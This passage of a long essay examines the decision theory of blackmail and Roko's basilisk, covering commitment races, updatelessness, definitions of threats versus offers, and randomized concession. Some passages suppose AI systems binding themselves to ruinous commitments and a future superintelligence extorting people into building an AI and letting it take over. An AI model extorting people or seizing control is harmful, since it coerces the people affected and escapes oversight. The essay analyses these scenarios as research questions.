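Another way to build agents who refuse, Schwarz suggests, is to change what they care about. A proud or vengeful CDT agent may prefer an outcome that harms both her and the blackmailer to giving in. With her usual payoffs, Alice would refuse under CDT if defying Bob were worth more than 90 to her. Blackmailers who know this avoid her, and she never has to act against her own preferences. But the value she places on defiance has to grow with the punishment. To refuse a $1 demand backed by a $1,000,000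 harm, she must value defiance at more than $999,999, and she would then refuse even a blackmailer who had made the threat without predicting her response.

### A theory of what to commit to

MacAskill suggests that much of FDT's appeal can be kept by distinguishing a standard for judging acts from a procedure for choosing them. In chess, the standard is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would lose to one who followed good rules of thumb. He proposes using CDT to judge both acts and dispositions, along with everything else, by their expected effects. It may then be right to be a person who refuses blackmail, even though each act of refusing is wrong. He doubts that the best procedure for a real person would look much like FDT, since nobody could do its calculations from moment to moment.

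One could go further and read logical decision theories as accounts of what to commit to instead of what to do. An agent would resolve now that, in every future situation, she will do whatever it would have been best to commit to beforehand. This resolution is sensible even under CDT, at least for predictions that nobody has made yet. When a threat comes, she refuses because of her earlier resolution. She need not believe that refusing changes a past prediction or is the best act available to her.

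This reading explains why each side finds the other's position so strange. It also makes the refusal look more human, since people do keep promises and resolutions after they stop being convenient. But it doesn't settle the disagreement. If the agent can't break her commitment, she has no decision left to make when she sees the bomb. If she can, Schwarz can ask why she shouldn't, and he has already rejected the answer "I would have wanted to be bound." The reading also covers fewer cases than UDT does, because a CDT agent sees no point in making a commitment too late to influence the prediction.

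Alice may be better placed than someone who has already received a blackmail letter, because Bob does not exist yet. If he will choose his policy by studying records of her, she can still cause him to expect a refusal by becoming known for refusing. A causal decision theorist can recommend this without accepting FDT. The recommendation no longer applies if Alice is convinced that Bob will punish refusal whatever his records show.

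### What the dispute means for the basilisk

The views differ about the blackmailer as well as the victim:

| View | Would a blackmailer punish a past refusal? | Would a victim pay a threat she believes? |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | No, unless something has already bound him to | Yes, if paying costs less than the expected punishment |
| FDT and UDT | Yes, if the policy of punishing is profitable overall | No, if he decides whether to threaten by predicting her accurately enough |
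| LDT as a theory of commitment | Yes, if he has committed himself to it | No, if she has committed herself to refuse |

If both Alice and Bob follow CDT, there is no basilisk. But CDT does not protect Alice from a Bob who follows some other theory, or whose builders have committed him to punishing, because she treats his threat as a fact about the world. A victim does worst when the blackmailer can commit himself and the victim judges each act by its consequences alone.

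Someone can agree with Schwarz that the victim should pay the dollar and still refuse to give Bob anything. Schwarz's victim knows that the blackmailer exists, what he wants, and that he will carry out his threat. Alice knows none of this about Bob, and under CDT she should not give in unless she has good reason to believe all of it.

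## The objection that the blackmailer can commit first

The case for refusing assumes that Bob predicts how Alice would respond and threatens her only if he expects her to pay. But Bob could also resolve to punish refusal whatever he expects her to do. People who accept logical decision theory raise this objection because the reasoning that supports Alice's refusal also seems to support Bob's stubbornness. Alice wants Bob to foresee that she will refuse despite any threat, so that he leaves her alone, but he wants her to pay because she foresees that he will punish her for refusing.

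### Two equilibria

The following table uses the same payoffs as before but compares policies instead of acts. So if Bob never makes a threat, Alice loses nothing by having a policy of giving in.

| | Alice gives in to threats | Alice refuses all threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bob punishes refusal | Alice −10, Bob +50 | Alice −100, Bob −1 |
| Bob never punishes | Alice 0, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

The table contains the two equilibria mentioned earlier. In "threaten and pay", Alice would lose another 90 by switching to refusal, and Bob would lose 50 by dropping the threat. In "do not threaten and refuse", Bob would lose 1 by starting to punish refusal, and Alice would gain nothing by becoming willing to pay.

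The equilibrium without a threat is more fragile. If Alice treats Bob's policy as fixed, giving in is never worse for her than refusing, and it is much better if he punishes refusal. Refusing helps her only if it affects which policy Bob adopts.

The equilibrium they reach depends on whose policy responds to the other's. If Bob learns that Alice refuses all threats before he settles on his own policy, he does best to leave her alone. If Alice learns that Bob punishes refusal before she settles on hers, she pays, because she loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing. If each settles on a policy without knowing the other's, he may threaten her while she refuses, which is the worst outcome for both.

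An agent has the first move if the other agent takes its policy as given, even if it lives later. Alice lives before Bob, but in Roko's argument she works out his policy and then chooses hers, so Bob has the first move. If Bob instead takes her policy as given, she does.

An updateless Alice does not always refuse. Suppose she loses 10 if she pays and 100 if she is punished. A fraction c of the blackmailers she might face are stubborn, so they threaten her whatever her policy is and punish her if she refuses. The others predict her perfectly and threaten her only if she would pay, and she cannot tell the two kinds apart. She loses 10 if her policy is to pay and 100c on average if her policy is to refuse, so she should refuse only if c is below 10%.

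Blackmailers would therefore gain if more than 10% of them were stubborn. A Bob who follows a logical decision theory may reason that others like him will decide as he does. The same reasoning leads an agent to cooperate with her twin. If all these Bobs choose to be stubborn, Alice pays and each of them gains 50. But victims who reason alike could refuse no matter how common stubborn blackmailers are, and each stubborn Bob would then lose 1. Both sides can use this argument, so it doesn't show which of them should give way.

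### The Baron and the Countess

Armstrong (2010), in *The Blackmail Equation*, describes a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop at SIAI. A baron demands hush money from a countess with whom he has had an affair. If he reveals it, each of them loses 100. If she pays, 10 passes from her to him. The baron can choose among four tactics:

| Baron's tactic | Countess's best reply | Baron | Countess |
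|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal only if she does not pay | Pay | +10 | −10 |
| Reveal only if she pays | Do not pay | 0 | 0 |
| Never reveal | Do not pay | 0 | 0 |
| Always reveal | Do not pay | −100 | −100 |

The baron has to model the countess, who has to model him, and this could go on forever. He avoids the regress by assuming that she would know whichever tactic he adopted. He then works out her best reply to each tactic and picks the tactic that leaves him best off, which is blackmail. Revealing the affair would hurt him as much as her, but she pays, so he never has to reveal it. Armstrong remarks that the baron could just as well vow to burn down his own palace, provided he could really bind himself to do it.

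The baron wins because the countess treats his tactic as something she cannot influence, and he knows this. Yudkowsky called the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". Two people cannot have this advantage over each other, because each would have to be right that the other took his behaviour as given. But a third person could have it over the baron. If the countess's brother, an archduke, promised to shoot the baron for blackmailing her or revealing the affair, the baron would keep quiet.

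According to Armstrong, the predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage. It makes the contents of the box depend on the agent's choice. An agent who takes one box responds sensibly to a conditional policy she cannot change, as the countess does when she pays.

### Whether prediction helps

In Armstrong's formal version, the countess correctly predicts the baron's tactic by running his program. His commitment works because of her accurate prediction, although the word "epistemic" suggests that he wins by being the better predictor. If she could not predict him or otherwise come to believe his threat, he would gain nothing by binding himself.

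A commenter therefore argues that the baron's advantage comes from how the two agents act on what they know, and that only a countess with a defective decision algorithm would pay. Armstrong replies that nobody yet has an algorithm that reliably responds to offers but not to threats, so by the commenter's standard every algorithm that people can currently design is defective.

Yudkowsky also objected that the countess need not lose. He said the model shows only that a countess designed in a particular way can fall victim to the baron. In his view, she could decide not to pay whatever the baron does, and if he then gets stuck endlessly trying to model her, that is no reason for her to pay. Yudkowsky thought the most likely resolution was to "respond to offers, not to threats", but he did not supply an algorithm for doing so.

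The commenters also disagree about whether it matters who commits first. One says that whoever commits first wins, since a vow by the countess is useless once the baron has bound himself to reveal the affair. Another answers that an agent's source code already determines what it will do in every situation, so it never becomes committed at a particular moment. It can only discover what it would do and tell others. This is a fair point about programs, but the countess still loses if her program responds to what she learns about the baron's and his does not respond to hers.

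A third suggestion is that the countess should pay only blackmailers who would threaten her even if she were certain to refuse, provided nobody deliberately made them that way. The baron could not then profit by making himself stubborn. For this to work, the countess would have to know why he was stubborn, and the baron would have to know her policy before he bound himself. Another commenter predicts a "precommitment arms race" in which she vows to reveal the affair herself if he blackmails her, he vows to blackmail her regardless, and they continue until one gives in or both are ruined.

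The same comments cite Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which discusses the problem. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can always read each other's intentions. One has a bomb and enslaves the other by making himself into someone who always carries out his threats. The slave escapes by making himself into someone who always ignores threats. This works only because the master foolishly failed to threaten in advance that he would ignore such a change. Later the master absent-mindedly repeats his old threat to get a coconut, the slave ignores it, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to acquire the disposition but irrational for him to act on it. Schwarz takes the same view of refusing blackmail.

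### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) describes the general danger in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. His standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws out her steering wheel, the other has to swerve or crash. If both do this at the same moment, they crash.

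The agents in these races care only about the expected consequences of their acts, not about how they came to face those consequences. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and will themselves give in to any threat they believe.

An agent can learn about another's commitments just by thinking about him. If Alice thinks hard about Bob, she may work out that he is stubborn, and she will then be in the countess's position. She therefore has a reason to commit before she thinks much about him, but that is also when she knows least about which commitments are wise.

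In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies, but they have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. One thinks that nobody should demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. To see how these can differ, suppose that the two AIs are dividing 100 units of some resource, and that neither gets anything unless they agree. The first AI can use at most 50 units but gets twice as much value from each as the second does. The Nash solution gives it 50 units, worth 100 to it, and leaves the second with 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it a third of the units, so that each side's share is worth about 67. The first AI asks for the 50 units it considers fair, the second considers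 that bullying, and their commitments to punish bullies lead to war.

Kokotajlo doesn't claim that this will usually happen. But he thinks AIs could make devastating commitments more easily than humans, because they could alter their own code. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how badly this would have gone if she had been able to bind herself to the threat.

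He had once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he couldn't truly commit to it. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, based on whatever one believes at the time. As he explains in a comment, an updateless agent may also be a coward. If she starts out believing that someone has already committed to a demand, the policy she judges best may be to give in.

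One reader objects that a driver can defeat the steering-wheel trick by wearing a blindfold, since a commitment is useless if the other side cannot see it. Kokotajlo answers that a blindfold doesn't stop the other driver from seeing her, and that driving blindfolded is itself a commitment to act on what she already believed. Alice does something similar if she declines to model Bob. This protects her if he knows she isn't modeling him, but not if he has committed to punishing her anyway.

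Another reader suggests making commitments with exceptions, so that an agent can change course if she meets someone with an incompatible commitment. Kokotajlo replies that she still has to choose the exceptions. While doing so, she may realise that a certain kind of blackmailer will threaten her whatever she does, and making an exception for him would mean giving in.

### Different starting beliefs

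Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that two updateless agents cannot be relied on to avoid such a clash. An updateless agent adopts the policy that looks best by her prior probabilities, so two agents with different priors may choose policies that are disastrous together.

This can happen to Alice and Bob even if both calculate correctly. Suppose Alice believes that 5% of blackmailers are stubborn and that the rest will leave her alone if she would refuse. She then expects to lose 5 by refusing and 10 by paying, so she refuses. Suppose Bob believes that being stubborn has a 5% chance of making someone like her pay. His expected gain from being stubborn is 0.05 × 50 − 0.95 × 1 = 1.55, so he commits to punishing refusal. She loses 100 and he loses 1, although each chose the best policy given their own prior and neither prior is obviously unreasonable.

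The natural remedy is for both to learn more before they act. Soto argues that an agent who lets her actions depend on what she learns can adapt to her circumstances, but also gives others a way to influence her. A driver in Chicken who always responds to what the other driver does will never crash, but anyone who knows this about her can drive straight at her and win.

A card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019) shows, in a simpler setting, how an agent can lose by responding to information. A player draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may reveal it. Her opponent then states the probability p that the card is high, and she loses p² dollars. When she draws a low card, she is tempted to reveal it because she would then lose nothing. But if she always does this, her opponent will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card,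 or 50 cents per game on average. If she never reveals her card, p is always one half and she loses 25 cents each time.

An updateless player keeps her low card hidden, which counts in favour of the theory. In Chicken, however, each player wants to be the one who doesn't respond. Abram Demski, quoted by Soto, calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

Yudkowsky rejects this picture in the comments on Soto's post. He says an updateless agent doesn't need to stay ignorant, because she responds to new information as her past self would have wanted. Soto agrees that she can learn as much as she likes, but argues that her prior determines how she will use what she learns, so agents with different priors will use it differently. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't show that their priors would lead them to compatible policies.

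Soto thinks it is less than 50% likely that superintelligences will converge in a way that reliably avoids these races. He says he doesn't know which kind of agent would survive longer. Agents that never respond might destroy themselves in conflicts, while agents that always respond might lose most of their resources to bullies.

### Whether anyone has to give way

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky writes that races to commit first "only occur between agents who will, in some sense, act like idiots" when they meet someone who appears committed. If Alice never gives way to an earlier commitment, Bob gains nothing by making one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a rule for answering unfair demands, under which nobody gains by asking for more than a fair share.

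Kokotajlo largely agrees that agents who deserve to be called rational don't give in to threats. But he fears that people will build AIs that follow the standard textbook theories, which do give in. He also distinguishes between exploiting an agent and harming her. Nobody can use threats to exploit a rock, or an agent who never gives in to them. But she may still suffer terribly if she meets someone who has already committed to hurting everyone who refuses.

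Such a person need not be an idiot. Another commenter points out that he may have committed himself because it looked profitable beforehand, just as Alice commits to refusing because that looks safer beforehand. A further reply is that Bob can use Yudkowsky's reasoning too. Alice refuses unfair demands to give Bob a reason to be fair, and Bob can punish people for having that policy to give them a reason to drop it. Each plan fails if the other person does not respond to the incentive.

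Yudkowsky could answer that sufficiently intelligent agents will recognise which of these policies is sensible. He says he invented TDT because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and he recommends similar doubt about commitment races. This doubt is a reason to look for a solution, but it does not provide one. In the symmetrical prisoner's dilemma, it is obvious what the agents should agree on, but it is much less obvious for Alice and Bob, who have different options and want different things.

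Wei Dai, who devised UDT, is less confident that a good solution exists even in theory. He writes that he has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that others seem to have got stuck at about the same place. Yudkowsky described how he would behave in one game, but Dai does not know how to generalise this into a decision theory, even one as informal as his own first descriptions of UDT. He thinks rational agents may simply try to win the races as cleverly as they can, or may end up with a messy mixture of racing and cooperation.

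Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He replied that he does not know how to resolve a basic structural issue, and that he had been describing properties a solution would need. He therefore describes how a sensible agent would behave without deriving that behaviour from TDT, UDT or FDT. For the basilisk, a derivation would have to show why Alice should hold out against a stubborn Bob without also giving Bob a reason to be stubborn.

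Kokotajlo is still fairly hopeful. He observes that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. Another participant replies that human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content, while a future superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI aligned with it and let that AI take over. This demand is close to what Roko's blackmailer wants, and governments could not suppress that blackmailer the way they suppress kidnappers, because it does not exist yet.

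### Discovering a stubborn blackmailer too late

An updateless agent is supposed to choose a policy for every situation in advance. *Embedded Agency* notes that this makes sense only if her earlier self can foresee all the situations that might arise. Real agents often fail to think of an important possibility at all, which is different from considering it unlikely.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) studies this problem with a version of Chicken. A driver faces an opponent who predicts her perfectly and chooses his best reply. She loses nothing if she goes straight and he swerves, 1 if she swerves and he goes straight, and 10 if they crash. If she is disposed to go straight whatever he does, he foresees this and swerves.

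But suppose some opponents are "crazy" and go straight regardless. If she always goes straight, she loses 10p on average, where p is the probability of meeting a crazy opponent. If she swerves whenever she sees her opponent going straight, she loses 1, because even a normal opponent will take advantage of that policy. So she should go straight only if p is below one tenth. Alice has the same threshold when she faces a mixture of stubborn and ordinary Bobs, because her punishment is also ten times her payment.

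Now suppose the driver adopted her policy before she had considered that crazy opponents might exist. The possibility first occurs to her when she sees a car coming straight at her. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps to her plan. An open-minded one asks what probability she should have given to crazy opponents at the start, and adopts the policy that would have been best by that prior. She doesn't raise the probability merely because a car is coming at her. If the prior she should have had is above one tenth, she swerves.

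But a normal opponent can foresee this and go straight on purpose to make her think of crazy opponents. She then loses 1 to someone who would have swerved for a closed-minded driver. The paper therefore also defines a more cautious agent, who refuses to revise her policy whenever doing so would leave her open to such exploitation. This agent is safe from normal opponents but crashes into crazy ones, even if she now thinks crazy opponents are common enough to make swerving the better policy.

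The example shows that an agent whose awareness can grow cannot always both follow the best policy by her revised prior and avoid exploitation. Macé and colleagues prefer the best policy and accept that others will sometimes exploit her. In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, they argue that she should judge commitments by the prior she should have had, because otherwise she would have to keep relying on a view of the world that she knows was incomplete. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) also defends open-minded updatelessness.

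These results rest on strong assumptions. The opponent always predicts Alice correctly and is aware of every possibility from the start. The model also assumes a method for deciding what prior she should have had, and it leaves out uncertainty about logical facts, which is central when Alice reasons about Bob's program. So she cannot use the model to work out how likely Bob is to be stubborn.

Kokotajlo objects that open-mindedness does not end commitment races, because agents can still influence what others become aware of. A blackmailer could threaten an open-minded agent to make her think of blackmailers like him for the first time and give in. Readers who first learned about acausal blackmail from Roko's post were in a similar position. If they were open-minded, their response should have depended on how common they ought to have thought stubborn blackmailers were before reading the post,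 not on how vividly Roko described one.

### Programs that read each other

Another line of research studies agents who commit by handing over a program that can read the other side's program before acting. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) traces this work to Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed in 2004 that such programs can cooperate fully even in a game played only once. His programs were brittle because they relied on both sides' code matching exactly. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will too, even if their code differs.

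This shows that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, but not that the agents will reach it. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post points out that a program might accept only an outcome barely better for its partner than mutual defection. In the dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, a program could require its partner to always cooperate while it cooperates only slightly more than half the time. The partner would average just over 1 and the program nearly 2.5. The partner does better by accepting than by defecting, so it faces the same choice as the countess.

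*Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that commitments that rely on reading code run into trouble when the other side cannot inspect the whole program, or when its owner can change it after the inspection. Experiments cited in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* found both cooperation and deception among language models playing games in which they could read each other's programs. If Alice and Bob can each rewrite their programs after the other has examined them, she has less reason to believe that he will punish her, and he has less reason to believe that she will refuse.

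## What separates a threat from an offer

Yudkowsky's policy of accepting acausal trades and ignoring acausal blackmail is useful to Alice only if she can tell the two apart. If she mistakes a threat for an offer, she complies with a blackmailer and gives others a reason to threaten her. With the opposite mistake, she turns down a deal that would have helped her.

In ordinary English, blackmail is a threat to reveal information, and extortion is the general term, as Ravid and Raemon explain in *Blackmail / Extortion*. Writers on decision theory usually call both blackmail.

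### One demand, two baselines

Suppose a shopkeeper can pay the police 10. If she pays, her shop is safe, and if she refuses, someone will wreck it and she will lose 100. Armstrong (2013) uses a similar example in *Duller blackmail definitions* to show that the same two outcomes can make up a threat or an offer. It is an offer if the police are promising to protect the shop from criminals, and a threat if they are promising not to smash it up themselves.

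The difference is the baseline, which is what would have happened if the police had demanded nothing. If criminals would have wrecked the shop, paying leaves the shopkeeper 90 better off than the baseline and refusing leaves her no worse off. If nobody would have touched it, paying leaves her 10 worse off and refusing leaves her 100 worse off.

The baseline also affects what she should do. If the police smash only the shops of people they expect to pay, she saves 10 by being known to refuse. If the danger comes from criminals, refusing leaves her 90 worse off than paying, because the criminals will wreck the shop unless the police protect it, whatever her reputation.

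Richard Kennaway, a commenter on Armstrong's post, thinks the baseline is a plain fact, the state of things before the negotiation. A seller adds an option and leaves the buyer free to walk away, whereas a blackmailer removes the option of carrying on as before. Vladimir Nesov replies with the case of a landslide already closing in on someone's uninsured house, where the state of things before any negotiation includes a coming disaster. If a program already determines that Bob will punish Alice, she needs some reason to treat his decision differently from the landslide.

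Armstrong's own counterexample is a contract to build a car for £100. The contract doesn't mention the colour, because black paint costs £1 and green costs £150, and the buyer assumes the car will be black. The builder then commits to painting it green unless he gets another £10. Kennaway finds this case easy to classify, since both sides had presumed the car would be black. But that presumption comes from what people expect of car builders, and two machines from different civilisations might not share any such expectations.

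### Whether blackmail is a basic concept

Nesov (2010), in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, doubts that decision theory needs the concept. People intuitively think of a default as roughly what happens if nobody does anything special. In blackmail, another agent leaves you with two options that are both worse for you than the default. If both are better, you are bargaining.

But by the time Alice has to choose, the default is no longer possible. She can only lose 10 or lose 100, whether Bob is a blackmailer or a rescuer. Without a default, she could regard any failure to hurt her as a kindness, as in Nesov's example of the "charitable gift of not blowing up your car".

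Nesov suggests that a situation feels like "blackmail" when your mind has worked out, by a process you don't understand, that you should not cooperate. If so, advising Alice to ignore blackmail only tells her to refuse whatever she ought to refuse, and leaves her to identify those cases by intuition. That doesn't help someone who has to program a machine.

Several commenters thought the default was easy to find, because it is what would have happened if the blackmailer had never got in touch. The reply was that this never happened either, so there is no clear reason for it to matter more than any other unreal situation, such as the Flying Spaghetti Monster (a joke deity) handing over $1,000. The best answer in the exchange is that a commitment to refuse could have prevented the threat, but no commitment could have made the monster exist. This is surely right, but it assumes we know what would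 have followed from a different choice, and functional decision theory has no general method for working that out.

Nesov's argument is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the word "blackmail" as a shortcut when they don't know how the other party's behaviour depends on their own. It does not show that threats and offers are the same. If Alice knows how Bob's behaviour depends on hers, she can work out her best policy, as the shopkeeper can, without calling anything blackmail.

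### The baron and the winged sandal

Armstrong also tested a definition of blackmail in a comic story about the baron and the countess. On this definition, the baron blackmails the countess if he does something that is bad for him in itself, if it makes sense only as a way of forcing her to benefit him, and if she would rather he could not do it. The definition fits his first scheme, in which he orders an acolyte to publish their love letters unless she gives him a precious vase. The trouble is that it also fits most of what he does next:

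- The countess owns one of the god Hermes's winged sandals. The baron plans to buy the other, which he doesn't want, and sell it to her at an inflated price. He spends money only to make her pay, and she would rather buy it herself, but this is ordinary speculation.
- He remembers that he already owns the sandal and has ordered his household to give it to charity. He cancels the gift. He has no use for the sandal except to sell it to her, but all he has done is keep his own property.
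- A puppy chews up the sandal, so he gives the god Hephaestus his useless phone in return for a new one. This keeps the god too busy to make one for her. The baron meets the definition again, although he has had something made that she wants.
- He vows to accept no less than 20 silver pieces for a sandal that cost him 19.98. He would gain by selling at 19.99, so refusing that price makes sense only as a way to get more. By this standard, anyone who haggles is a blackmailer.

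He then considers giving her the sandal as a present and decides against it. Armstrong asks whether even that decision is blackmail.

Oscar Cunningham, another commenter, proposed a definition based on the victim's regrets. A commitment is blackmail if it makes the victim wish she had committed earlier to refusing and had let the other side know. Armstrong answered that this covered every example he had come up with, including the sales. The definition also covers self-defense. If a woman is known to kick and scratch anybody who grabs her purse, a thief might wish he had convinced her beforehand that he would take it however hard she fought, so on Cunningham's definition she is blackmailing him into leaving her alone.

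Armstrong later tried a more formal account in *Extortion and trade negotiations*. The threatener can leave the default alone or make a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists, and if she resists, he carries out the threat or backs down. It is extortion if:

- surrender is the best outcome for the threatener
- surrender is worse for the victim than the default
- carrying out the threat is worse for the threatener than backing down or leaving the default alone
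- carrying out the threat is worse for the victim than the default

The last condition excludes a negotiator who only threatens to walk away. Bob meets all four conditions. He gets 50 if Alice surrenders, which is his best outcome, and she loses 10 compared with a default of zero. If he carries out the threat, he loses 1 and she loses 100.

The sandal case is still ambiguous. If the default is that the baron never buys the sandal, the countess could have got it cheaply, and he meets all four conditions. If the default is that he owns it and they make no deal, she gains by buying it from him, so he is only trading. Armstrong concedes that everything depends on the default, and that people often disagree about what it is. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets took it to be that a country may station missiles on its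 allies' territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. Armstrong also imagines two people, one with food and one with water, who will both die unless they trade. Death is an odd default for judging their offers, because neither would ever let it happen.

### Three tests

Other people have proposed simpler tests. The table applies three of them to the basilisk, to a shop that withholds goods until the customer pays, and to a prison sentence for theft that the state announces in advance.

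| Test for a threat | Basilisk | Shop | Prison for theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| He would not do it if it could not influence the victim | Threat | Usually an offer | Threat, if the aim is deterrence |
| It harms both sides | Threat | Depends on the baseline | Threat, if prison costs the state money |
| The victim would prefer that he had never modelled her | Threat | Usually an offer | Threat to a would-be thief |

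Yudkowsky proposed a version of the influence test in the comments on Armstrong's post. If the blackmailer would lose something by publishing the letters, he would not publish them if his victim were someone who ignored such threats. A shop counts as trading under this test, because it would keep its goods for other customers even if it could not influence this one. The test is less clear when the seller would lose nothing by handing over the goods. A commenter on Nesov's post mentions nineteenth-century railway companies that put uncomfortable benches in third class so that passengers would pay for second, and software firms that disable features until the user buys the professional version. These companies do this only to influence customers, and many people resent it. But someone who refused on principle to buy second-class tickets would not necessarily be better off.

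Another commenter points out that the influence test also gives blackmailers an incentive to become crueller, because their threats would then look like offers. Under the test, a man who demands $1,000 to save a drowning child is making a threat if he would otherwise have saved the child for nothing, but offering a service if he doesn't care about the child. Similarly, a Bob who enjoyed punishing people would no longer count as making a threat, although Alice would be in just as much danger. She could only reply by asking what he would have been like if he had never expected anyone to respond to incentives, which is even harder to establish.

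Requiring the threatened act to harm both sides gives too much weight to the threatener's losses. Bob counts as a blackmailer because he loses 1 by punishing Alice, but she would have just as much to fear if he lost nothing. By this test, a state that replaced prison with a profitable fine would no longer be making a threat, which is absurd. The test also needs a baseline for measuring harm. If a customer doesn't buy a coffee, both she and the café do worse than if she had bought it, but neither does worse than if she had stayed at home.

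These two tests can differ from ordinary usage. Suppose a newspaper has offered the baron $100,000 for the letters, and out of friendship he lets the countess have them for $50,000. Most people would still call this blackmail, but neither test counts it as a threat, because he would publish if she ignored him and would profit from doing so. This is the right result for her decision, since he would not leave her alone even if he knew she would refuse.

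The third test comes closest to explaining why Alice should care about the difference. A commenter on Nesov's post wants a blackmailer to pick someone else but wants a trader to pick him. Similarly, Alice would prefer that Bob had never thought about her, whereas a customer is usually glad that somebody thought people like her might want coffee. The comparison has to be with a case where Bob never models Alice at all, because once he has started, she would rather he modelled her accurately and saw that she would refuse.

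This test is too lenient towards greedy sellers. Armstrong imagines the owner of a trinket that can save a civilisation from certain death, who demands 99.9% of everything the civilisation is worth. Its members would rather have met him than died, so by this test he is making an offer. Yudkowsky treats this as a dispute over how to divide the gains from trade. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider a similar case, in which two players must agree on how to split $100. Insisting on $80 seems close to blackmail, but Miller and his colleagues find it hard to say how it differs from reasonably asking for $50, or from a barista who refuses to hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. An AI that refused anything resembling blackmail might therefore be unable to make ordinary purchases.

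Cunningham thinks blackmail is a dispute of this kind. If the baron and the countess would each lose 100 from the letters' release, destroying the letters saves them 200 in total. The obvious division is for each to keep 100, with no payment between them. If he demands 10 from her, he is trying to take 110 and leave her 90. Another commenter on Armstrong's post, wedrifid, compares blackmail to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. He suggests, not entirely seriously, that people call a proposal blackmail when they have decided to reject it. Nesov found wedrifid's account satisfactory because the game covers both the refusal and the judgement of fairness. But neither comparison settles a case unless both sides agree on which division is fair, and the Americans and the Soviets would have disagreed about that too.

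### Why the basilisk is a threat, and the cases that stay hard

Bob counts as a blackmailer on nearly every definition because nobody tortures Alice under either plausible baseline, whether he never exists or exists but ignores her. He has to go out of his way to hurt her, and he would do it only because he expects the policy to bring in money.

Bob is harder to classify if he tortures nobody but admits only donors to the paradise he creates. He is making an offer if the baseline is a world in which he never exists, since the people he excludes have lost nothing, but a threat if the baseline is a benevolent AI that would have admitted them for free. Roko's blackmailer was supposed to be benevolent, which favours calling it a threat. In practice, Alice needs to know whether Bob would let everyone in if he expected people to refuse his terms.

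Moral duties can also change the baseline. Someone responding to *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* suggested that the baseline is whatever a person ought to do, so demanding money to save a drowning child is extortion even if the person demanding it would otherwise have walked past. *Factors of extortion scenarios* discusses laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. An egoist who would not have helped could complain of extortion, but most people have reason to support such laws because the average person benefits from them. Someone defending Bob could similarly argue that reluctant donors are failing to rescue the many people who will die before he is built. Even if Alice accepted that she had a duty to give, it would not follow that torture was a fair penalty or that paying was her best policy.

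Criminal law may be the most awkward case for a rule of ignoring threats. One commenter on Nesov's post worries that the rule would require him to ignore the law, and finds it ugly to make exceptions for a list of approved organisations. Comparing policies gives a better reason to obey the law. A state usually punishes a thief without first predicting whether the penalty would have deterred him in particular, so a policy of ignoring penalties would not keep him out of prison. He is in the same position as someone facing a stubborn blackmailer. Alice gains by refusing only if Bob decides whether to threaten her by predicting her response, and she cannot tell from the threat alone whether he does.

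## Proposed repairs beyond flat refusal

Most blackmailers have nothing to gain from threatening an agent who never gives in, but she suffers the full punishment if a stubborn one carries out the threat anyway. In ordinary bargaining, the same inflexibility prevents two people from trading if their ideas of a fair price differ even slightly. Several repairs are meant to keep the benefits of refusal while reducing these losses. Some change how often the victim gives in, while others change what a threat can do to her or when a commitment becomes binding.

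### Conceding at random

Yudkowsky's repair began with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer and a responder have $10 to divide. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) notes that a responder who follows CDT accepts even $1, so a proposer who knows this keeps $9. An updateless responder can instead reject any offer below $9, and a CDT proposer who foresees this offers $9. When both players follow a logical decision theory, each would like to be the one who holds out for the larger share.

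Suppose the responder thinks $5 is fair. If she always accepts less, proposers will offer less. If she always rejects less, she will get nothing from a proposer who believes her fair share is $4.99. Yudkowsky suggests that she accept a low offer with a probability just small enough that the proposer doesn't profit from making it. If he demands $6 and offers her $4, she accepts with probability slightly under 5/6. On average he gets slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so he would have done better to offer an even split.

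For any offer q below $5, Yudkowsky gives the probability of acceptance as

p = (5/(10 − q))^1.01

The exponent keeps the proposer's average payoff just below $5 and lowers it slightly more as he demands more. If he offers $4, the responder has an 83% chance of accepting, so he averages $4.98 and she averages $3.32. If he offers $1, the chance falls to 55%, so he averages about $4.97 and she averages 55 cents.

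This protection costs the responder money. When she is offered $4, both players get nothing about one time in six, so she gets $3.32 on average. That is 68 cents less than she would get by accepting every time, but far better than the nothing she would get by refusing outright.

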